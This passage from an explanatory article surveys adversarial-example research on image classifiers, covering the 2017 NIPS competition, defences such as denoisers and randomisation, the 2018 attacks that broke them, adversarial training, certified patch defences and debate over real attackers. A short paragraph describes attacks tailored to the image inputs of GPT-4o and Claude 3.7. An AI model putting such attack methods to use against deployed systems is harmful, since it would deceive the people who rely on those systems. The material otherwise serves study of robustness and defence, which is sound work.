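where the weights w add up to one. In tests, images made this way with three other models fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time. Averaging the models' probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%. Adversarially trained models remained harder to fool. When the team left one of them out and attacked six others, the images fooled it only 23% to 40% of the time.

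The final entry attacked eight models that anyone could download. According to Sharma and colleagues, the team chose them mainly because defenders were likely to use them. If a defender built on one of the eight, the contest's black-box attack became close to a white-box one. This made a large difference in the official results, which are reproduced in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The winning attack fooled three of the public models 93% to 97% of the time, but the top three defences only 13.6%, 43.2% and 43.9% of the time. The lowest figure was against TSAIL's own defence and matches the attack's worst score against any defence.

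Guessing the opponent's model mattered even more in the targeted track. TSAIL's targeted images did not transfer at all in its own tests, so the team concentrated on a few popular models. Its winning score of 40.2% mostly reflects how many defenders relied on those models.

Takuya Akiba and two colleagues at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, took fourth place in the non-targeted track with a very different attack. They trained a neural network in advance to turn any photograph into an adversarial one, so processing each batch took only 76 seconds. Many of the altered pictures had faint patterns like jigsaw pieces, and classifiers tended to label them "jigsaw puzzle".

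### A denoiser trained on a classifier's features

TSAIL's defence cleaned each image before classifying it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first tried the obvious approach. They trained a network to estimate the perturbation in an adversarial image and subtract it, and they measured success by how close the cleaned image x̂ came to the original x, pixel by pixel:

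L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

At ε = 16, this cut the difference from the original by about 60%. It raised the classifier's accuracy against attacks transferred from another model, but not against attacks made on the classifier itself. When an attack had used the classifier's own gradients, the remainder grew as it passed through the layers, until by the last ones it had nearly the same effect as the full attack. The team therefore changed the loss and compared what the classifier made of the two images:

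L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l(x) is the output of one of the classifier's last layers, l, for image x. The classifier itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only the denoiser. Under this loss, a leftover change that the classifier ignores costs almost nothing, while one that alters its internal features costs a lot.

The table gives Inception v3's accuracy at ε = 16. The "ensemble" row is for a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models, without a denoiser.

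| Defence | Clean images | Attacks on Inception v3 itself | Attacks transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |

The attacks in the third column used Inception v3's gradients but did not take the denoiser into account, so their results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

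Liao and colleagues found that the feature-trained denoiser's output differed more from the original photograph, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial image did. The denoiser removes some of the attacker's changes, but it also adds changes of its own that push the classifier back towards the right answer.

For the contest they trained four denoisers, one for each of four classifiers, and averaged the classifiers' logits. The training images came from 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on groups of models. Many rival teams used attacks of this type, which may help explain why the defence did well on average but badly against its worst opponent.

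### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up defence, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), needed no new training. It enlarges each picture to a random size and places it at a random position on a black background of 331 by 331 pixels. A picture with sides of r pixels can sit in (331 − r + 1)² positions, so one enlarged to 320 pixels has 12 × 12 = 144. Across every size from 299 to 330 pixels, one image has 12,528 possible versions, and an attacker cannot know which one the classifier will receive.

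Random resizing raised Inception v3's accuracy against the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack from 0% to 96.9%. Accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, whose images had also survived printing best in 2016, rose only from 33.0% to 52.4% at ε = 10. The researchers therefore combined random resizing with ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, a public model that already resisted one-step attacks. In the contest, they classified 30 random versions of each image, about half of them flipped left to right, and averaged the predictions.

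The organisers had entered the same public model by itself as a baseline, and it scored 77.3%, which would have placed it 56th. With random resizing, padding and flipping, it scored 92.4%.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who worked alone and came fourth, used an even simpler filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a block of two by two. When an attack had been made on four adversarially trained models, the four together misclassified every image without the filter and 39% with it. The filter hardly helped an ordinary Inception v4. (Researchers who knew how the two top defences worked later broke both.)

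### The average and the worst case

| Rank | Defence | Score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (random resizing) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko (median filter) | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Rafael Moraes's defence came 24th but had the highest worst-case score of all 107 defences. Its average score was 8 percentage points below the winner's, while its worst-case score was 42 points above.

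For security, a defence's worst case matters more than its average score, because attackers look for a method that works and use it again. If 145 attacks counted in the final, a defence could fail completely against one of them and lose less than 0.7 percentage points. The average also depends on which attacks were entered. Dozens of weak or similar attacks favour a defence that handles those well, and the 65 targeted attacks, which aimed at a particular wrong answer, were often poor at causing errors of any kind.

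Averaging makes more sense for the attacks. An attacker who can't see the target has to pick one method and hope it works. An attack's average score across the defences estimates the chance that it will, at least if those defences resemble real systems.

| Track | Attack | Score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | TSAIL (1st) | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Non-targeted | Sangxia (2nd) | 77.7% | 34.1% |
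| Non-targeted | Best baseline, fast gradient sign method | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Targeted | TSAIL (1st) | 40.2% | 0% |
| Targeted | Best baseline, 20-step iterative attack | 20.0% | 0% |

Sangxia Huang of Sony, working alone, finished half a point behind TSAIL in the non-targeted track and did much better against the toughest defence. Huang's attack optimised each image over small random changes of perspective, much as expectation over transformation does, which may have helped it work against defences that distort the picture. In the targeted track, every attack failed completely against at least one defence.

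Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge the low worst-case scores but still conclude that practical systems may be able to reach a reasonable level of robustness against black-box attacks. That conclusion is generous, because some attack fooled even the defence with the best worst-case score on nearly half the images, although the attack's inventor had never seen that defence.

Even the worst score is rather lenient, because it assumes that the attacker uses one method for every image, whereas an attacker with several methods could choose the best for each. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gave a defence credit for an image only if it withstood all of five attacks. By this rule, the 2017 winner's accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% with two of the attacks removed.

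### The contests of 2018

The 2017 entrants had to publish their code, so the next year's teams could start from the winning programs. The CAAD 2018 contest had nearly the same rules but fixed ε at 32 and allowed only 100 seconds per 100 images, on a faster processor. In a practice round, Sharma and colleagues entered TSAIL's attack with seven steps instead of ten and came seventh. They then switched to the Preferred Networks approach and won the non-targeted track by doubling the size of the perturbations from a network trained for ε = 16. In their tests at the new limit, this attack fooled the 2017 winning defence on all 1,000 development images and the runner-up on 99.9%.

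They also found that targeted attacks can transfer. Blurring the gradient slightly at each step raised the success rate against the 2017 winning defence from 0% to 62.9%, with only ten steps. Targeted attacks in 2017 evidently failed to transfer because of the methods used.

Their winning attack usually made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they set their own defence to give its second choice whenever that was its first. This raised accuracy against the attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, and they came third in the defence track. The trick shows how far doing well in a contest can be from providing security. CAAD 2018 scored defences by the all-or-nothing rule, with 48 attacks, and the feature denoising team's entry classified 50.6% of the images correctly.

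The NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge changed the format more thoroughly. Brendel and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Papernot, argued that it's much easier to resist generic images made for unknown models than an attack designed for one's own. They let each attack send a model up to 1,000 trial versions of every image and see the labels it gave. There was no fixed ε. For each image they took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model, and the model's score was the median of these sizes:

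model score = median over images of ( minimum over attacks of ‖x′ − x‖₂ )

A model therefore gained nothing by resisting weak attacks, which corrects the main fault of the 2017 scoring.

### The images in use today

Researchers still use the 1,000 development pictures to measure how well attacks transfer. *IDATA* (2026), which presents a new attack, calls them a standard benchmark. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. Many of those attacks build on the momentum method. With images made on ResNet-50 at ε = 16, the momentum attack fooled the 2017 denoiser on 17.9% of the pictures, and a newer attack, OPS, did so on 98.1%. Several other recent attacks did no better than an older refinement of the momentum method, which the paper attributes to unfair comparisons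 in the original papers.

The pictures have also been used to test chatbots that accept images. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), researchers worked out how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 divide a picture into small squares, then designed attacks for each model. With ε = 8, the attack designed for GPT-4o made it give the chosen wrong answer for 86.5% of the pictures, but succeeded on only 4.5% with Claude 3.7. The attack designed for Claude 3.7 also worked better on GPT-4o, succeeding on 62.5% of the pictures compared with 18.5% on Claude 3.7.

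Some users of the pictures get their source wrong. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) attributes them to ImageNet's 2012 contest set, but the organisers had collected new ones so that nobody could tune a program to familiar images. After nine years of use these are familiar too, and an attack tuned to do well on the same 1,000 pictures may do less well on others.

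## Which defences against these attacks have held up?

Two kinds of defence have held up, and both give only partial protection. Adversarial training with a strong iterative attack helps against faint changes to a whole picture. Certified defences against patches guarantee the right answer for some pictures, as long as the patch is small. Most of the other defences proposed in 2017 and 2018, including several from Google Brain, failed once attackers took them into account.

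### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Researchers had mainly tried adversarial training on small problems, such as handwritten digits, until Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to Inception v3 and ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 training pictures in each batch with adversarial versions made against the current model. To make these, they used a one-step version of the least-likely class method from the printing experiment, with a step of size ε. They drew a new ε for each picture because a model trained with one fixed ε resisted only changes of that size. The table shows top-1 accuracy, with ε = 16 for the attacks.

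| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step attacks almost removed their effect but did next to nothing against iterative attacks. Training on iterative attacks brought no benefit either. Kurakin and colleagues still saw some protection against black-box attackers, because only 9% to 15% of the iterative images that fooled one model also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% of images made with the fast gradient sign method.

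Kurakin and colleagues also found that a model trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method classified 87.0% of adversarial pictures correctly, but only 76.6% of clean ones. This was strange because an attack should not make pictures easier to recognise. They call the cause label leaking. The fast method uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds contains a clue to that label. If cats tend to receive one kind of pattern and dogs another, the model can learn to use the pattern instead of recognising the animal.

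Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, which is one reason for aiming at the least likely class. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose patterns are harder to predict. The 2014 digit classifier had leaked labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000, too few for anyone to notice.

### How a model can hide its gradient

The high score against one-step attacks was misleading for another reason. Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes, and each picture is a single pixel that an attacker can make up to 8 levels lighter or darker. The model gives the wrong answer when its loss exceeds 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half.

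| Change to the pixel | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of model A | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss of model B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

On model A the loss rises to the right, so the fast gradient sign method adds 8 and causes an error. On model B a small wrinkle in the loss around the original picture reverses the slope, so the attack subtracts 8 and makes the model more confident of the correct answer. Model B still makes the same mistake as model A at +8, even though it looks robust. An attacker could find that mistake by attacking model A and transferring the result, or by taking a random step first. From +4, for instance, the slope points towards the error.

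*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found gradient masking in the adversarially trained Inception v3. One-step attacks on the model itself caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, while attacks transferred from an ordinary Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%, even though an attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Adding a random step before the gradient step in the direct attack raised its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

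Pictures made by attacking the model were also less effective against other, undefended models, which means it had not simply memorised the attack. During training, the model's own parameters determine how strong the attack is, so the model can lower its loss by making the attack weaker instead of by becoming robust.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial images from other models that have already finished training, so the new model cannot weaken those attacks. The table shows its effect on Inception-ResNet v2 at ε = 16. The last column gives accuracy against the worst of 20 attacks transferred from models that played no part in the training.

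| Training | Clean pictures | One-step attack on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The method lowers accuracy slightly in the second column, where the earlier score was inflated, and raises it more in the third. It still failed against iterative attacks by attackers who had the model's parameters. In the first practice round of the NIPS competition, the model came first out of 70 entries with 95.3%. Its creators then published it, so other teams could attack it directly, and it scored 77.3% in the final. The drop shows that the earlier score depended partly on secrecy, though some of it may reflect stronger attacks from teams that had had longer to work on them.

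### What attackers did in 2018

Google Brain's next two defences were more ambitious, since they were meant to resist attackers who knew everything about the model. *Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, changed how a network receives its input. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where each 1 marks a tenth that the value exceeds. A small change to 0.69 leaves the code the same. The encoding was meant to stop networks from responding almost linearly to pixels, which the fast gradient sign method exploits. On CIFAR-10, the encoding combined with adversarial training raised reported accuracy under attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

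But a code that changes in jumps has no useful slope, so the defence also masked the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round this by running the real encoding forwards and replacing the jumps with smooth ramps only when computing the gradient. (A later attack used a simple version of this method to include a real printer.) Accuracy dropped to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues' own results were already a sign of the problem, because transferred pictures had reduced accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack had reduced it only to about 80%.

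Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding and eight other defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the six was random resizing and padding, the competition's runner-up. Its inventors had considered it computationally impossible to attack all the randomised versions of an image at once. Expectation over transformation uses only a sample of those versions at each step, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

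An existing attack was enough to break the denoiser that won the competition. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack with a random start, through both. Liao and colleagues had not tested their denoiser against such attacks, but Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, which is hard to dispute.

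The last of these defences was logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that penalises a model for giving different raw scores to a clean picture x and its adversarial version x′:

total loss = J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here J is the usual loss of adversarial training, f gives the logits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the model to label both pictures as a cat. The extra term also trains it to give them similar logits, because they are versions of the same picture. On ImageNet at ε up to 16, reported accuracy rose from 3.9% with PGD training alone to 27.9%. Adversarial pictures made with the new model also cut the accuracy of an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%.

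Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) allowed up to 1,000, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The training had made the loss bumpier around each picture, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

| Defence | Test set | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
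|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | about 80% (ε = 8) | 30% (ε = 8) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% (ε = 8) |
| Denoiser | ImageNet | 67.4% (ε = 16) | 0% (ε = 4) |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet | 27.9% (ε = 16) | 0.6% (ε = 16) |

The refutation in the last row strictly applies only to the models that Google had released, which Engstrom and colleagues attacked. The inventors replied that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. Even so, the refutation leaves little reason to trust a figure based on a ten-step attack.

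### The approach that survived

Aleksander Madry and colleagues had proposed in 2017 to train a model on the worst picture an attacker can find. They choose the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of J(x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and approximate the inner maximum with PGD. Athalye and colleagues could not bring this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 47% at ε = 8, and found no sign of masked gradients. A related method also withstood their attacks, but it had claimed much less, about 16% at half that ε.

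This approach probably survived because the attack used in training is nearly as strong as those used in testing, so the model gains less from tricks that defeat only a weak attack. But at 47% accuracy, it still misclassifies more than half the pictures in a dataset with only ten classes. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues' version reached only 3.9% at twice the ε.

### Guarantees against patches

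Training against small changes helps little against patches, because an attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount. But a patch is confined to one area, so it is possible to prove that some pictures are safe from every patch of a given size, whatever its design.

One type of certified defence uses voting. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the common method, in which a classifier labels many pieces of the picture separately and the defence outputs the most frequent label. Suppose the defender cuts a picture of a stop sign into 20 vertical strips, each 10 pixels wide. A patch 15 pixels wide can touch at most three strips and so change at most three votes.

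| | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | "Yield" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, clean | 12 | 5 | 3 | Stop |
| Picture 1, worst patch | 9 | 8 | 3 | Stop |
| Picture 2, clean | 11 | 6 | 3 | Stop |
| Picture 2, worst patch | 8 | 9 | 3 | Speed limit |

Each vote that the patch moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than twice the number of strips the patch can touch. Here the patch can touch three strips, so Picture 1, with a lead of seven, gets a certificate. Picture 2, with a lead of five, does not, although a real patch might well fail to win all three votes. The drawback is lower accuracy, because a strip contains little information. The best early defences that restricted the network to small regions classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for ordinary models.

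*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoided this loss by covering parts of the picture and running an ordinary classifier on the rest. The defence moves a mask across the picture so that at least one position hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer for every position, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise it takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it, and tries a second mask in every position. If a minority answer stays the same for every second mask, the defence returns it. If none does, the defence returns the majority answer from the first round.

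To certify a picture, the defender checks that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose a patch then changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". When a mask hides the patch, the classifier outputs "stop", and it still does under any second mask, because every such pair passed the check. When a mask misses the patch, the classifier may output "speed limit", but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore "stop", so the defence rejects "speed limit". The defence therefore returns "stop" whichever label has the majority at first.

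On ImageNet this defence classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the picture. The certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy under such an attack, because an attacker would not necessarily succeed on all of the other 22% or so that the model classifies correctly when clean but cannot certify.

### Newer certificates and what they leave out

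Checking pairs of masks is slow. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single round, with masks arranged so that exactly k of them hide any possible patch. It reports up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class, on the assumption that those answers came from the k masks that hid the patch. By itself, this rule seems easy to attack. With 12 masks and k = 3, an attacker who changes three of the other nine answers to "speed limit" gives that class exactly three votes. The reported improvement therefore looks less secure than PatchCleanser's figure, which follows from the check on pairs.

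Road signs are hard to defend with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified hardly any signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, because the classifiers often misread signs with parts hidden. Training the classifiers on masked pictures largely fixed this.

| Classifier | Certified, original | Certified, mask-aware training | Accuracy under a real attack, original | Accuracy under a real attack, mask-aware training |
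|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. These are large gains, but they come from 2,000 digital pictures and one training run per model. Each picture also took 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of their 630 pairs, and a car would have to repeat this for every sign in every frame.

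The main limit of these certificates is patch size. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, 2% is a square about 32 pixels wide. Karmon and colleagues tested corner patches of that size, but the original toaster patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably. The guarantee also assumes a single patch. The stop sign attack of 2017 used several stickers, and a poster over the whole sign leaves nothing to classify once a mask hides it. Xiang and colleagues can extend their method to two patches or to other shapes, but the defender must still decide in advance what to expect.

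The certificate also requires a clean picture with a known label, so it measures a defence's performance on a test set, but a car cannot use it to check whether the sign ahead is safe. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

The newest defence for robots, which must do more than label images correctly, has no certificate. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images, so that the model's attention stays on the objects in its task rather than the patch. Under their own patch, which covered 5% of the picture, the failure rate in simulation fell from 100% to an average of 28.6%. On a real arm, success under attack rose from 23% to 65%. But they describe the retrained robot as recovering under the same patch that stopped the original. The defences of 2018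 also did well against attacks made for the undefended model, so a patch designed against the retrained robot would be a much more informative test.

### Small perturbations since 2018

For small changes to a whole picture, the best-documented progress comes from scaling up Madry's method, the defence that survived. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used a later variant of it to train a CIFAR-10 model that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. The previous record was 71.07%, and the 2018 figure was 47% at the same ε, against weaker attacks. The 2024 model scored 93.68% on clean pictures, so the attack still lowers its accuracy by about 20 points.

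Much of the improvement came from data. The researchers trained the model on 500 million pictures, seven out of eight of them from image generators. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. They also found that earlier teams had used networks too large for their computing budgets. A network with less than a third of the parameters of an earlier record holder reached 71.59% on the same computing budget, about a percentage point higher than that record holder.

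Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap with human performance. The record model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

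## Was this research aimed at a real danger?

The research was partly aimed at a real danger. People try to fool machine learning systems, and the worry that attackers would misuse more powerful AI looks reasonable now. But researchers who have searched for real attacks have found no documented case of harm from the method this field studied most, which is to make a small change to an input, computed from a model's gradient. As early as 2018, some Google Brain researchers doubted that such changes were any attacker's best option.

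### The reasons the researchers gave

In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues gave the short-term example that someone might alter a spam image so that a social network's filter lets it through. In the long term, they expected AI to become much more powerful, and warned that attackers could use similar weaknesses to take control of it. For this reason they called robustness "an important part of the AI safety problem".

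The patch paper had a narrower aim. Many defences of the time dealt only with small changes, partly for security reasons. Brown and colleagues argued that an attacker could make a large, visible change instead. One of them, Justin Gilmer, helped turn this objection into a general critique seven months later.

### What would a real attacker do?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared the field's usual assumptions with what real attackers can do. Four of the five authors, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They also sorted attackers into five classes by the inputs they may supply.

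| Class | What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems ordinary to people | A banned visitor whose disguise has to fool a camera without alerting the guards |
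| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found none. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, has no reason to keep the change small, because viewers don't mind an obviously cropped picture. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker can still use an obvious change if a subtle one fails. The usual limits on the size of a change are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it usually counts as a large change.

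"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" asked, for each attack described in the literature, whether someone with that goal would choose a small perturbation over an attack that needs no machine learning. The most common example was a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car crash. A subtle pattern takes expertise to make and may not work on the car's system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, so the designers of a self-driving car already have to make it safe when a sign is missing.

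This argument is strong for attacks that hide a sign, especially since most of the printed patches later tested on production cars had no effect. It applies less well to fake signs that look like graffiti to people, because knocking something over cannot make a car brake on an empty road. A plain copy of a real sign might also make the car brake, though, so the disguise matters only if the attacker has to avoid notice.

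Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Suppose an undefended model misclassifies 5% of unaltered pictures and a defended one 12%. With 20 pictures, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding an error in the undefended model and a 92% chance in the defended one. Many published defences raised the error rate on unaltered pictures, so they made this attack easier.

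Gilmer and colleagues then tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within the limit it was designed for, a change of up to 0.3 in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, without limiting how much, people could still read every digit but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it within six tries about half the time. Robustness to small changes evidently did not extend to other changes that people would find harmless.

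### Goodfellow's disagreement

Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but disagreed with part of it. Gilmer and the others argued that a model with more errors should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. For instance, the fast gradient sign method finds errors reliably, even though it can produce only a tiny share of all possible images.

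Goodfellow suggested choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. If they supply a share p of the pictures, then

accuracy = (1 − p) · (accuracy on clean pictures) + p · (accuracy under attack)

Suppose an undefended model scores 80% on clean pictures and 0% under attack, while a defended one scores 76% and 36%. The defended model is more accurate overall if attackers are present more than 10% of the time. In the paper's real example, logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

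This is a sensible way to decide, but it depends on knowing the accuracy under attack. If a stronger attack reduced the 36% to 1%, the defence would be worth using only when p was above 80%. The 7.1% figure came from a ten-step attack, and a longer attack later reduced the accuracy of the released logit pairing models to almost zero.

### A contest with no limit on the change

In September 2018, Brown and Olsson pointed out in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. They announced a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs and computer-generated images. The defending model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain.

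An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that a picture obviously showed a bird, or obviously showed a bicycle, and the model confidently gave the other answer. The judges would reject ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle. Attackers could study a defence's code and parameters, and one confident mistake was enough to break it.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) required each model to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, because a model could otherwise avoid all mistakes by always abstaining. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and the rest would go to attackers. These rules avoided two weaknesses of the 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the defences and a defence could score well on average while failing completely against one attack.

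The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks to check that the task was possible. The table shows three of the entries, with accuracy measured at 80% coverage, so a model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Entry | Date | Clean | Rotated or shifted | SPSA attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain's ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
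| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Like SPSA, the boundary attack makes small changes without using the model's gradient. Entrants knew all the warm-up attacks in advance, so the perfect score does not show that the model could resist unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to work only against the warm-up attacks.

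The contest itself seems never to have started. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still says the organisers are checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's directory entry, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*.

### The case for studying small changes

Removing the limit on the change made attacks more realistic but harder to study. Human judges had to check every picture, so the contest rules allowed attackers only ten submissions a day. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that such attacks are difficult to compare fairly and that it is unclear how to define a provable defence against them. Researchers can compare attacks fairly and define provable defences when the change has a fixed limit.

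Small changes are also relevant to stronger attackers, because anyone free to make large changes can make small ones too. A model that fails on small changes is therefore not secure against these attackers either. A model that withstands small changes can still fail on larger ones, as the experiment with the digits' backgrounds showed.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Goodfellow, Kurakin and others, also gives a scientific reason for the research. Models that beat people on ordinary tests can do no better than guessing after small changes to their inputs, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Gilmer and colleagues accept such reasons, and object only when researchers present this work as a security improvement without identifying a realistic attacker.

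### Evidence about real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples.

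They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 its detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the pages more closely and found tricks that people had known for decades.

This sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An optimised attack could make a detector confident of the wrong answer, and the sample would miss it. An incident database also misses attacks that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in the slides for their 2023 talk than in their title, and admit that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

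Attackers might not bother with adversarial examples. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few trial queries as possible, the teams in first and third place used only their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries. Researchers rarely consider how much money or effort an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost, and none counted human effort.

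*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence of documented cases" of harm from gradient-based attacks on systems in use, even though the 2013 paper on adversarial examples has over 18,000 citations. People who try to fool cameras usually do something simple, such as wearing a mask. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues and so adds little independent evidence.

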